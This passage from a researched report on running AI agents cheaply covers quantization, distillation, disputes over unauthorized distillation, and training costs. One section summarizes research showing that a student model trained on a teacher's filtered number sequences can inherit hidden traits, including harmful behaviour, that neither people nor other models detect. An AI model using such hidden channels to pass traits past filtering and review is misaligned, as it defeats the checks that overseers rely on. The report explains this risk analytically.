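Researchers first worked on quantizing models after training, since few people can afford to train one. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 shaped the field, and two of them are still common.

GPTQ rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. Suppose two of the weights in the table, 0.14 and 0.34, always receive the same input, so only their sum of 0.48 affects the output. Rounding them separately gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. GPTQ would round the first to 0.1, add the missing 0.04 to the second, and round the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. The sum is then 0.5, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. In a real model, GPTQ uses a sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate which inputs are correlated.

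AWQ reduces rounding error in the weights that matter most. It uses calibration data to find the channels with the largest activations, multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching activations by the same factor. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.14 normally becomes 0.1, an error of 0.04. With a factor of 2 and the same rounding step, it becomes 0.28, rounds to 0.3 and has the effect of 0.15, which reduces the error to 0.01.

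SmoothQuant uses the same algebra to make activations easier to round. If one channel's activations are ten times as large as the others, dividing them by ten and multiplying the corresponding weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. This removes the outliers from the activations by shifting their extra scale to the weights, which are usually easier to round.

Later methods such as QuaRot and FlatQuant transform whole groups of values, which spreads an outlier over many numbers. Liu and colleagues compared quantization methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning. For 4-bit weights, AWQ and GPTQ each did better in about half of the comparisons, and they preferred AWQ because it is quicker to apply and less sensitive to the calibration data. FlatQuant was usually best when activations were quantized too. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, a model with 32 billion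 weights lost 2.3 points under FlatQuant and 12.2 under plain MXFP4.

A quantization method that works better on some models can do worse on others. QuaRot compressed the caches of the larger models to 4 bits with almost no loss, but the average score of a 7-billion-weight model fell from 63 to 6. The smaller model had very large outliers in a part of the cache calculation that QuaRot cannot treat separately. A simpler method lost 1.7 points on the same model.

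### Training a model to run in 4 bits

A developer can avoid much of the damage by including the rounding in training, a method called quantization-aware training. The software keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights. At each step it computes the model's output with weights rounded from this copy to 4 bits, so training also reduces the error that rounding causes. A tiny change in a weight usually disappears in rounding, which would leave training with no direction in which to adjust the weight. The software therefore applies each correction to the master copy as if there had been no rounding.

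According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, quantizing a model that reasons at length after it has been trained often causes a substantial drop in performance, because its outputs are so long. Moonshot therefore trained the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit integers after the main training run, and reports roughly twice the generation speed. It also ran all its published benchmarks at 4 bits, so anyone who downloads the model gets the version that produced the scores. The scores don't cover conversions that other people make later.

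Large open-weight models now commonly ship with 4-bit weights. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used the real 4-bit weights whenever the model generated text, so that it would behave the same in training as in use. Kimi K3 has MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. According to the model card reproduced in vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, Moonshot began quantization-aware training at supervised fine-tuning, the stage after the main training run. Only the routed experts use 4-bit weights, while attention, the output layer and the shared experts, which process every token, use more bits.

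*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) used more than 465 training runs on small models to estimate how precision affects performance. It concluded that rounding a finished model does more harm the more text the model was trained on, so that at some point extra training text makes the quantized model worse. The largest runs used 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is hard to tell whether the prediction holds at that scale, because the developers of the releases described above no longer rely on rounding after training.

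A model's speed depends on the type of number it uses as well as the number of bits. The AI hosting company vessl converted Kimi K3 from MXFP4 to 4-bit integers for older H200 chips, which can't calculate in 4-bit floating point. On the same 16 chips, with eight requests at a time, output rose by 18% and the wait for the first token fell by a third. A cluster of older chips may therefore run a published 4-bit model more slowly than its file size suggests.

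### How much accuracy it costs

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic test of rounding after training. They quantized reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and gave them competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. For the smallest and largest of their Qwen-based models, the best method at each setting changed the average score by this many points:

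| Setting | 1.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache at 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights at 4 bits | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Weights at 3 bits | −10.7 | −3.2 |
| Cache at 4 bits | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Cache at 3 bits | −11.0 | −2.2 |
| Weights, activations and cache at 4 bits | −10.3 | −2.3 |

Gains of a point or less are probably noise. Choosing the best method after seeing the scores also makes the results look slightly better than an operator should expect. Still, the results show a fairly clear pattern of no measurable loss at 8 bits, a loss of about a point with 4-bit weights, and losses that grow quickly at 3 bits, especially in small models.

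Losses on hard problems are larger than the averages. With everything at 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost nothing on school mathematics but 4.2 points on the competition problems. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on the competition problems, compared with 10 for a model of the same size that learned from a stronger model's outputs.

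Quantizing a large model is still usually better than running a small one at full precision. At 3 bits, the 32-billion-weight models used about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and scored around 17% higher on programming. This is useful to someone with a single graphics card, who has to choose between the two.

Most of these tests used short prompts, but agents work with long ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples, including searches for facts hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. The 8-bit methods lost less than 1% on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8%, GPTQ lost 2.7%, and bitsandbytes, the default in some popular software, lost 6.9%.

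The losses grew with the length of the input. At 128,000 tokens, a 4-bit method lowered the models' accuracy by up to 23% on average in one of the retrieval tests. The worst single result was a 59% drop for Llama 3.1 70B with bitsandbytes. The similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6% with the same method on the same test. Accuracy also fell more in other languages than in English, by up to five times as much.

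Those experiments reduced only the weights to 4 bits, so compressing the cache as well could have made the long-context results worse. On the other hand, the models date from 2024, and their developers had not trained them for 4 bits. vessl found no sign of a loss in a long-context test of its Kimi K3 conversion, but the test had only 100 questions and a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

### What changes in an agent

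An agent can make a mistake, read the error message and try again, so a quantized agent may reach the same final score with more errors on the way. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, looked for this in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They ran six Gemma and Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They tested ten combinations of model and subject area, with 456 conversations for each combination at each precision.

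Final scores didn't change significantly in any of the ten cases, but in two of them the agents made significantly more errors at 4 bits. The worst affected was Gemma-4-31B in telecoms support. The share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, and failed calls per conversation rose from 1.45 to 3.64. The 8-bit version showed no such increase.

The damage barely showed in the score because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They did not rerun the conversations, and an agent might behave differently under a stricter limit, but the calculation suggests that 4-bit quantization could do more harm in work where an agent can't retry, such as sending a payment.

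Hardly any of the errors were new. Of the 1,646 calls to unavailable tools at 4 bits, only 3 named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never tried. The researchers explain this by noting that a model gives every possible next token a score, and rounding adds a little noise to these scores. The noise can change which token scores highest only when the top scores are nearly tied, and those are the cases that the original model sometimes got wrong already. This would explain why Qwen 3.6, which almost never called an unavailable tool at 16 bits, didn't start doing so at 4 bits. It doesn't explain why another Gemma model, which made this error as often as Gemma-4-31B at full precision, barely got worse when quantized.

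The damage was also easy to repair. When the software listed the available tools after each failed call, the 4-bit agent's error rate fell from 38.3% to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the 16-bit agent had reached without help.

Quantization can also change how often coding agents use tools. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models 115 competition programming problems, three times each, with a tool for running code. At 16 bits, the smallest Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with the tool. After AWQ quantization, it solved none without the tool and 25 with it. The total fell only from 27 to 25, but the agent needed extra steps for nearly every success. Devstral used the tool less after quantization, trying it on 27% of problems instead of 42%.

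Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but their test could easily have missed one. The largest model's success rate fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ. If that drop is real, the quantized agent solves nearly a quarter fewer problems.

Extra steps reduce the saving. Gemma-4-31B made 29% more tool calls per conversation at 4 bits than at 16. *SteerDistill* (2026), which proposes a training method for quantized agents, reports that other quantized agents used 4,100 to 5,200 output tokens on the τ²-bench tasks they completed, against 3,900 at full precision. On the hypothetical server, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights raises the number of sessions by 38%. If each task then took 29% longer, the server would finish only about 7% more tasks. With the same increase in task time, going from 16 bits to 4 would still let it finish about 4.6 times as many tasks,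 instead of 6.

Quantization doesn't have to make outputs longer. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote about as much as before when quantization reduced accuracy only slightly, and wrote more only at aggressive settings such as 3-bit weights. The method in *SteerDistill* brought agents back to 4,000 tokens per completed task. An increase in length may be an early sign of damage that doesn't appear in the final score.

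Quantization may also make a model less willing to answer. In a test of factual biographies, Mekala and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable claim in 29% of its answers at 16 bits, 30% at 8 bits, and 52% with 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization. An agent that abstains more often is safer in one sense, since it makes fewer false claims, but someone has to take over the questions it leaves open. In an estimate of how much work agents can do unsupervised, an abstention therefore counts the same as a wrong answer that somebody notices.

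### How to spot a bad quantization

An estimator can start by checking how often the original model makes each kind of error on the intended task. If one kind is already common, quantization may multiply it, so errors of that kind are worth counting at both precisions. A low rate at full precision is reassuring, though the evidence for this comes from one benchmark and a handful of models.

The next step is to run both versions on the same tasks and compare more than the final score. Ordinary logs are enough to measure failed tool calls, calls per task, output length, the share of unanswered questions, and the success rate under a stricter limit on errors. That last measure matters if the real job allows few retries. The test tasks should be as long as the real ones and in the same language.

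Small tests can't show whether quantization makes a model slightly worse. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks, independent tests of the original and quantized versions need about 4,200 tasks each to distinguish a 2-point drop from chance. With 456 tasks each, the drop would have to be about 6 points. Comparing the versions task by task reduces the number needed, but a claim that quantization is "lossless" often means only that the test was too small to show a loss.

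The scoring rules can reverse the result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how well small 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered from temporary tool failures in twenty tasks. Under one prompt, Llama did 17.5 points better at 4 bits when each version was scored only on tasks it could complete when no tool failed. The two versions did equally well on tasks that both could complete this way. Over the whole process, including tasks that failed for other reasons, the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead. The last comparison is the relevant one for counting useful agents, because an owner needs the whole task done.

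An actor who buys tokens often can't run such a comparison, since the seller may not disclose the precision. The buyer can still rerun a fixed set of tasks periodically and watch for a jump in failed calls or output length, which could come from a change in either the precision or the seller's software.

### Why the gain runs out

Each halving of the bits per weight frees half as much memory as the one before. Going from 4 bits to 2 on the hypothetical server would free 250 GB and raise the number of sessions from 515 to 586, only 14% more. Even if the weights took up no space, the server would fit 658 sessions. The change from 4 bits to 2 also cuts the number of values each weight can take from 16 to 4, and the accuracy losses that begin at 3 bits get worse.

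Very low precision makes more sense when a model would not otherwise fit on the available hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces the experts of Kimi K3 to 2.5 bits, so the model fits on one eight-H200 server instead of two. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Its developers compared each layer's output before and after compression, then kept the sensitive layers at 3 or 4 bits and reduced parts of the others to 2. Most of the model still has to stay on the laptop's drive because it is far too large for memory, so running one slow session is a more realistic goal than running many agents.

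Compressing the caches further, to 4 bits, would let the server hold 1,030 sessions. Liu and colleagues found almost no loss at 4 bits in their larger models. But they tested outputs of little more than 10,000 tokens, and the agents of Jang and colleagues all had 16-bit caches, so neither result shows how well an agent with 100,000 tokens of context would work with a 4-bit cache. With 1,030 sessions, the server would also need about 58 minutes of every hour to process fresh input at 16-bit speed. Faster low-precision arithmetic would help, but adding memory for more sessions would no longer do much.

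The published figures already include much of the gain from quantization. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model used for the counts of agents per chip on the GB300 and B300, ships with 4-bit experts and a mostly 8-bit cache. Multiplying those counts by twelve, or even by two, to allow for quantization would count the same saving twice.

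## Distillation: a cheaper model trained on a stronger one

Once a model's weights are down to 4 bits each, running many more agents on the same server requires a model with fewer weights. Small models that learn only from ordinary text are usually much weaker than large ones. Distillation narrows the gap by letting a small "student" model learn from a strong "teacher" model.

### Soft targets

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with models that classify images and sounds. An ordinary training example is labeled with only the correct class, but a trained teacher model gives every class a probability, and the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative too. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher might give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one.

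The teacher first computes a raw score *zᵢ* for each class *i*, then converts the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)*

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly. With invented scores for the BMW picture:

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 99.3% | 70.3% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.67% | 20.2% |
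| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.5% |

The student trains at the same temperature to match these probabilities, called soft targets. The training software measures the mismatch as −Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ*, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. If a student got the BMW right but swapped the probabilities for the truck and the carrot, its penalty would rise by only 0.02 at a temperature of 1 but by 0.08 at a temperature of 4. Higher temperatures also shrink each correction by a factor of *T*², so Hinton and his coauthors multiplied the soft-target term by *T*² when they combined it with ordinary training on the correct labels. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

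In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made 74 when it was trained on the large network's soft targets. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the large network had also been trained with techniques against overfitting that the smaller one lacked.

In a second, more surprising experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after the researchers adjusted a single number that had made it too unlikely to answer "3". The student had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

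In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, so the teacher can provide a set of soft targets for every position in a text.

### Training on what the teacher writes

A developer who can use a teacher only through a paid service may get its text but not its probabilities. The simplest method is then to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them token by token, like any other text.

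Early results with this method were discouraging. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the students had picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its ability. On tasks that the training answers did not cover well, they hardly improved on the models they had started from.

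*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that the method could transfer ability too. R1 is a large reasoning model. DeepSeek used 800,000 training examples, many with the full reasoning, to train six students based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Creating the data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent turning its base model into R1.

DeepSeek also tried to train a small model without a teacher. It started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model as one of the students and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards successful attempts. This model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition math problems, while the distilled student solved 72.6%.

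The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 79.5% on the same problems for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that did learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek's result isn't an upper limit for the method in small models. DeepSeek's comparison still supports the conclusion that a developer with access to a strong teacher can get most of that performance with much less trial and error.

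The difference from 2023 probably comes from the training material. R1's students trained on long worked solutions, while the earlier students trained mostly on short chat answers. R1's students also started from stronger models, two of which were already specialised in mathematics.

### Grading the student's own attempts

Training on the teacher's text covers only situations that the teacher got into, which is a serious weakness for agents. When the student runs by itself and makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of its context. The context then looks less like the training data, so further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias.

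The effect grows with the length of the job. Suppose each model call has a 1% chance of a mistake from which the agent can't recover. At the 128 calls an hour in the developers' logs, the agent would have a 28% chance of getting through an hour without such a mistake. If it learned to recover from half of these mistakes, that chance would rise to 53%.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Training then makes a token less likely if the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did. This corrects the student in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Grading is fairly quick because the teacher can process the whole answer in parallel, as in prefill.

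*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

*D = average of ln(S(x) ÷ T(x)), over texts x that the student writes*

*S(x)* and *T(x)* are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the text, and the logarithm is a sum over its tokens. A token adds 2.3 if the student gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, but subtracts 0.2 if the teacher gave it 60%. Because the average covers only what the student writes, the objective penalizes answers that the teacher rates as improbable but hardly penalizes the student for not using some of the teacher's good approaches. The student may therefore end up with one way of solving a problem where the teacher has several.

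The method requires the teacher's token probabilities. A developer who has only the teacher's text can still derive feedback by comparing the student's attempts with the teacher's answers to the same question. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines this setting.

Compared with reinforcement learning, the teacher's grades provide much more information per attempt. A reward is a single number for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, while a teacher grades every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain the best-known comparison of the two, which Qwen's developers ran on a model with 8 billion weights. Both versions started from the same student, which had already trained on teachers' text:

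| Further training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The difference in score amounts to about two of the 30 problems, although the testers averaged the results of 64 attempts at each. The tenfold difference in computation is more impressive, but it excludes the computation used to create the teacher, which had gone through its own reinforcement learning.

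Qwen used the same approach for six released models, from 0.6 to 30 billion weights. Each model trained first on text from the teachers and then on its own graded attempts. This took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the flagship models' four-stage training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Ding and Zhang that trained a student on only the 20% of tokens it had rated least likely. This reproduced the full gain, and replacing the teacher's grades on those tokens with a fixed penalty worked about as well. In that setup, the student may have improved simply because training discouraged its least likely guesses.

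The teacher's grades can also put too much weight on style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that on mathematics problems, the teacher and the student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly over words of style as over the mathematics. Much of the training therefore went into copying the teacher's phrasing, so the 2023 problem of imitating style had evidently persisted in the newer method. They instead based the size of each correction on what the student had learned since its own base model, and used the teacher only to confirm the direction. For students of 1.7 to 8 billion weights, this raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 8 to 10 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

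### When a teacher is worth having

Distillation is only sometimes the best use of a training budget. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted formulas that predict a student's performance from its size, its amount of training text and the quality of its teacher. Distillation beat ordinary training when a good teacher already existed or when one teacher would serve many students. Even then, the advantage disappeared above a certain amount of computation, which was higher for larger students. Ordinary training was generally better for a developer who must train a teacher for a single student.

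They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between them is too large. These results concern the main training run, on general text, and may not apply to the later stages in which DeepSeek and Qwen distilled reasoning. Still, they fit industry practice. A laboratory that already has a flagship model can distil a family of cheaper ones from it, and an outsider can use a published model as the teacher without paying to train it.

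### Distilling agents

An agent's transcript records the teacher's answers, which tools it called, what they returned and what it did next. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), in most agent distillation a strong model does the tasks and a smaller one learns to reproduce the full transcripts. A developer can improve the data by discarding failures. That project, which trained a model to choose among 21 specialised agents, kept a transcript only if separate checking software confirmed that it ended in a valid plan.

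In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether very small models could learn to act as agents. They trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on a larger model's transcripts, which included searches and short programs. Across eight tests of factual and mathematical reasoning, agents with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights performed about as well as models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, respectively, that had learned only from written reasoning. Learning to use tools helped about as much as doubling or tripling the model's size, which makes sense because a model with tools doesn't have to recall every fact or do every calculation itself.

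A student's accuracy depends partly on what it is trained to reproduce. *AgentTune* (2026) distilled a 9-billion-weight agent into students of 0.5 and 1.5 billion for legal work. The students were trained to decide what to search for, but not to reproduce the documents that their tools returned. On questions about contracts, the smaller student reached 45.8%, compared with 41.0% when it was trained on those documents too. The larger student is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. But an agent that gets more than half of the contract questions wrong at the first attempt can't do much without supervision.

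A cheaper option is to leave the small model's weights unchanged. *REVEAL* (2026) tries to turn recorded transcripts of frontier models into signals that steer an open-weight agent while it runs. Its premise is that smaller open models often struggle with complicated tools and long tasks.

### What the student loses

The Qwen developers tested many models on the same benchmarks, so their results show how much performance two students lost. R1's student has 32 billion weights, all active. Qwen's has 30 billion, 3 billion of them active, and its teacher was either the flagship shown here or a model with 32 billion weights.

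| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1's student | Qwen3 flagship | Qwen3 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 37 billion | 32 billion | 22 billion | 3 billion |
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 81.5 | 70.9 |
| Calling functions | 56.9 | 53.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Following instructions in eight languages | 67.7 | 31.3 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
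| Creative writing | 85.5 | 55.0 | 84.6 | 79.1 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 82.7 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 71.9 |

R1's student did well on the 2024 problems but scored 20 points below its teacher on the 2025 ones. The 2025 competition took place after DeepSeek had published both models, so the drop suggests that some of the student's skill was specific to familiar material. Outside mathematics, the student scored less than half as high as R1 on following instructions and less than two-thirds as high on creative writing.

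DeepSeek's training examples were probably too narrow or too few to carry over everything R1 could do. The student's size doesn't explain the result, since QwQ-32B has the same number of weights and scored 69.5 on the 2025 problems and 68.3 on the instructions. R1's student learned its reasoning but lost much of the rest, unlike the students in 2023 that had learned ChatGPT's style without its reasoning.

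Qwen's student did much better than R1's, with a tenth of the active weights. It followed instructions as well as the flagship and nearly matched it in calling functions. It fell furthest behind the flagship on the newest mathematics problems and on knowledge of particular countries and languages. A small model can store fewer facts, which is a serious problem for a chatbot but a smaller one for an agent with a search engine.

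None of these tests resembles a full day of agent work. A student model can match its teacher at single function calls and still be unable to keep a project on track for hours.

### Traits that the training data don't show

A student model can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl about 12% of the time, and the student about 60%. Similarly, students of a model that had learned harmful behaviour sometimes gave harmful answers, even though their training data consisted only of numbers with no visible connection to harm.

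The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. The researchers explain that two models with the same starting weights react to training in similar ways, so imitating any output of the teacher pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, including those responsible for the trait. The numbers contain patterns specific to that family of weights, which is why neither a person nor another model detects anything suspicious in them.

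This limits the risk for small students, which matter most to an agent count. A model with a tenth of its teacher's weights can't share the teacher's starting point, so hidden traits should pass to it less easily. The risk is higher when a laboratory trains a new version of a model on text from an older version with the same base. Traits can also spread in more ordinary ways. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that when a teacher grades with written feedback in view, the student may pick up teacher preferences that have no basis in the feedback. A flaw acquired either way appears in every agent that runs on the student, and filtering the training text is not enough to rule it out.

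### Distillation without permission

A student model can learn from the teacher model's text alone, so anyone who can use a model can try to distil it, whether or not its owner agrees. Several American companies forbid this, and during 2026 they accused Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). It repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted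 coding, tool use and agents' reasoning.

The alleged scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In a later report, Anthropic named seven developers and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*). It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

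In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. AP asked four of the companies for comment and got no immediate response.

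China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers distil Chinese models too, according to the translation of its reply in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The last claim has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But the two cases differ in what the owner permits, because Kimi's weights are public and Claude's are not.

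*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime is one of the seven developers that Anthropic later named. Computer Weekly reports that the accusers themselves face claims that they trained on other people's work without permission.

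Evidence that the exchanges took place doesn't show how much they helped the Chinese developers. Anthropic claims that the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check its logs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

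DeepSeek needed 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to its student models. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are almost 190 times as many, easily enough to matter if a good part of them went into training. If each contained 1,000 useful tokens, they would total about 150 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. So exchanges on this scale could contribute a lot to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, but they couldn't replace the main training run. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February look few by either comparison.

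The ministry's strongest factual argument, made in July, is that some Chinese models came out so close in time to their American counterparts that there would have been little time for copying (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). But a developer can distil from the previous version of a model, or switch quickly to the new one. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

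For the number of agents, the more important limit is that a teacher's text can make a student more capable but doesn't make it cheap to run. A server can hold hundreds of sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro because the model is designed to compress its caches and use only some of its weights for each token.

### What a student adds to the count

With 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, the hypothetical server could run 515 sessions of its trillion-weight model. Suppose a student has a tenth of the weights, 100 billion in total and 4 billion active, at the same precision. With 100,000 tokens of context per session, the count depends on the student's cache:

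| Model | Weights | Cache per session | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 500 GB | 3.5 GB | 515 |
| Student, same cache | 50 GB | 3.5 GB | 644 |
| Student, half the cache | 50 GB | 1.75 GB | 1,288 |
| Student, a fifth of the cache | 50 GB | 0.7 GB | 3,220 |

Cutting the weights by 90% raises the number of agents by only 25%, not tenfold, if the cache stays the same size, because the weights are just over a fifth of the memory after quantization. For agents with long contexts, the size of the student's cache matters more than the number of its weights.

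The student's smaller number of active weights also cuts the arithmetic for fresh input by a factor of ten per agent. Processing that input for 1,288 student sessions would occupy the server for about 7 minutes of every hour, compared with 29 minutes for 515 teacher sessions. The student also fits on a single chip, which could run 136 sessions. The teacher's weights alone would need two chips, so an owner with only one could not run the teacher at all.

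More sessions don't necessarily mean more finished work. For a fixed server,

*tasks finished per hour = sessions × success rate ÷ hours per attempt*

With half the cache, the student runs 2.5 times as many sessions as the teacher. If attempts take equally long, it finishes more tasks as long as its success rate is above 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of the teacher's. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, the student must succeed more than 24% of the time. That threshold rises to 31% if the student needs 30% more time per attempt.

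This assumes that finding out which attempts failed costs nothing. If someone has to check every attempt, the cost per finished task is the cost of the attempt plus the cost of the check, divided by the success rate. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with the teacher and $4 with the student, and the teacher again succeeds 60% of the time:

| Cost of checking one attempt | Success rate at which the student breaks even |
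|---|---|
| $0 | 24% |
| $10 | 42% |
| $50 | 54% |

A mediocre student model may still save money on tasks where software can test the result automatically, as with much programming. If an expert has to read everything the student produces, it must be almost as good as its teacher, because the expert's time costs more than the tokens.

The break-even point also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a job consists of stages that must all succeed, and the teacher completes each stage with a probability of 99% and the student with 98%. Over 10 stages, the teacher finishes 90% of its jobs and the student 82%, but the student can run more sessions on the same server, so it finishes about 2.3 times as many jobs. At 90 stages, the success rates fall to 40% and 16%, and the two finish about the same number. At 200 stages, the student finishes only a third as many jobs as the teacher. An owner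 with both short and long jobs would therefore do best to run the student on the short ones and the teacher on the long ones.

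## What it costs to train or adapt the model

Somebody has to pay for a model before an actor can run agents on it. A frontier laboratory pays to develop a model with new capabilities. A competitor that builds a similar model a year later pays less because it can see what worked. Adapting a published model to a particular job may take only one chip for a day.

### The price of one training run

The best-known training bill belongs to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China:

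| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run (pretraining) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

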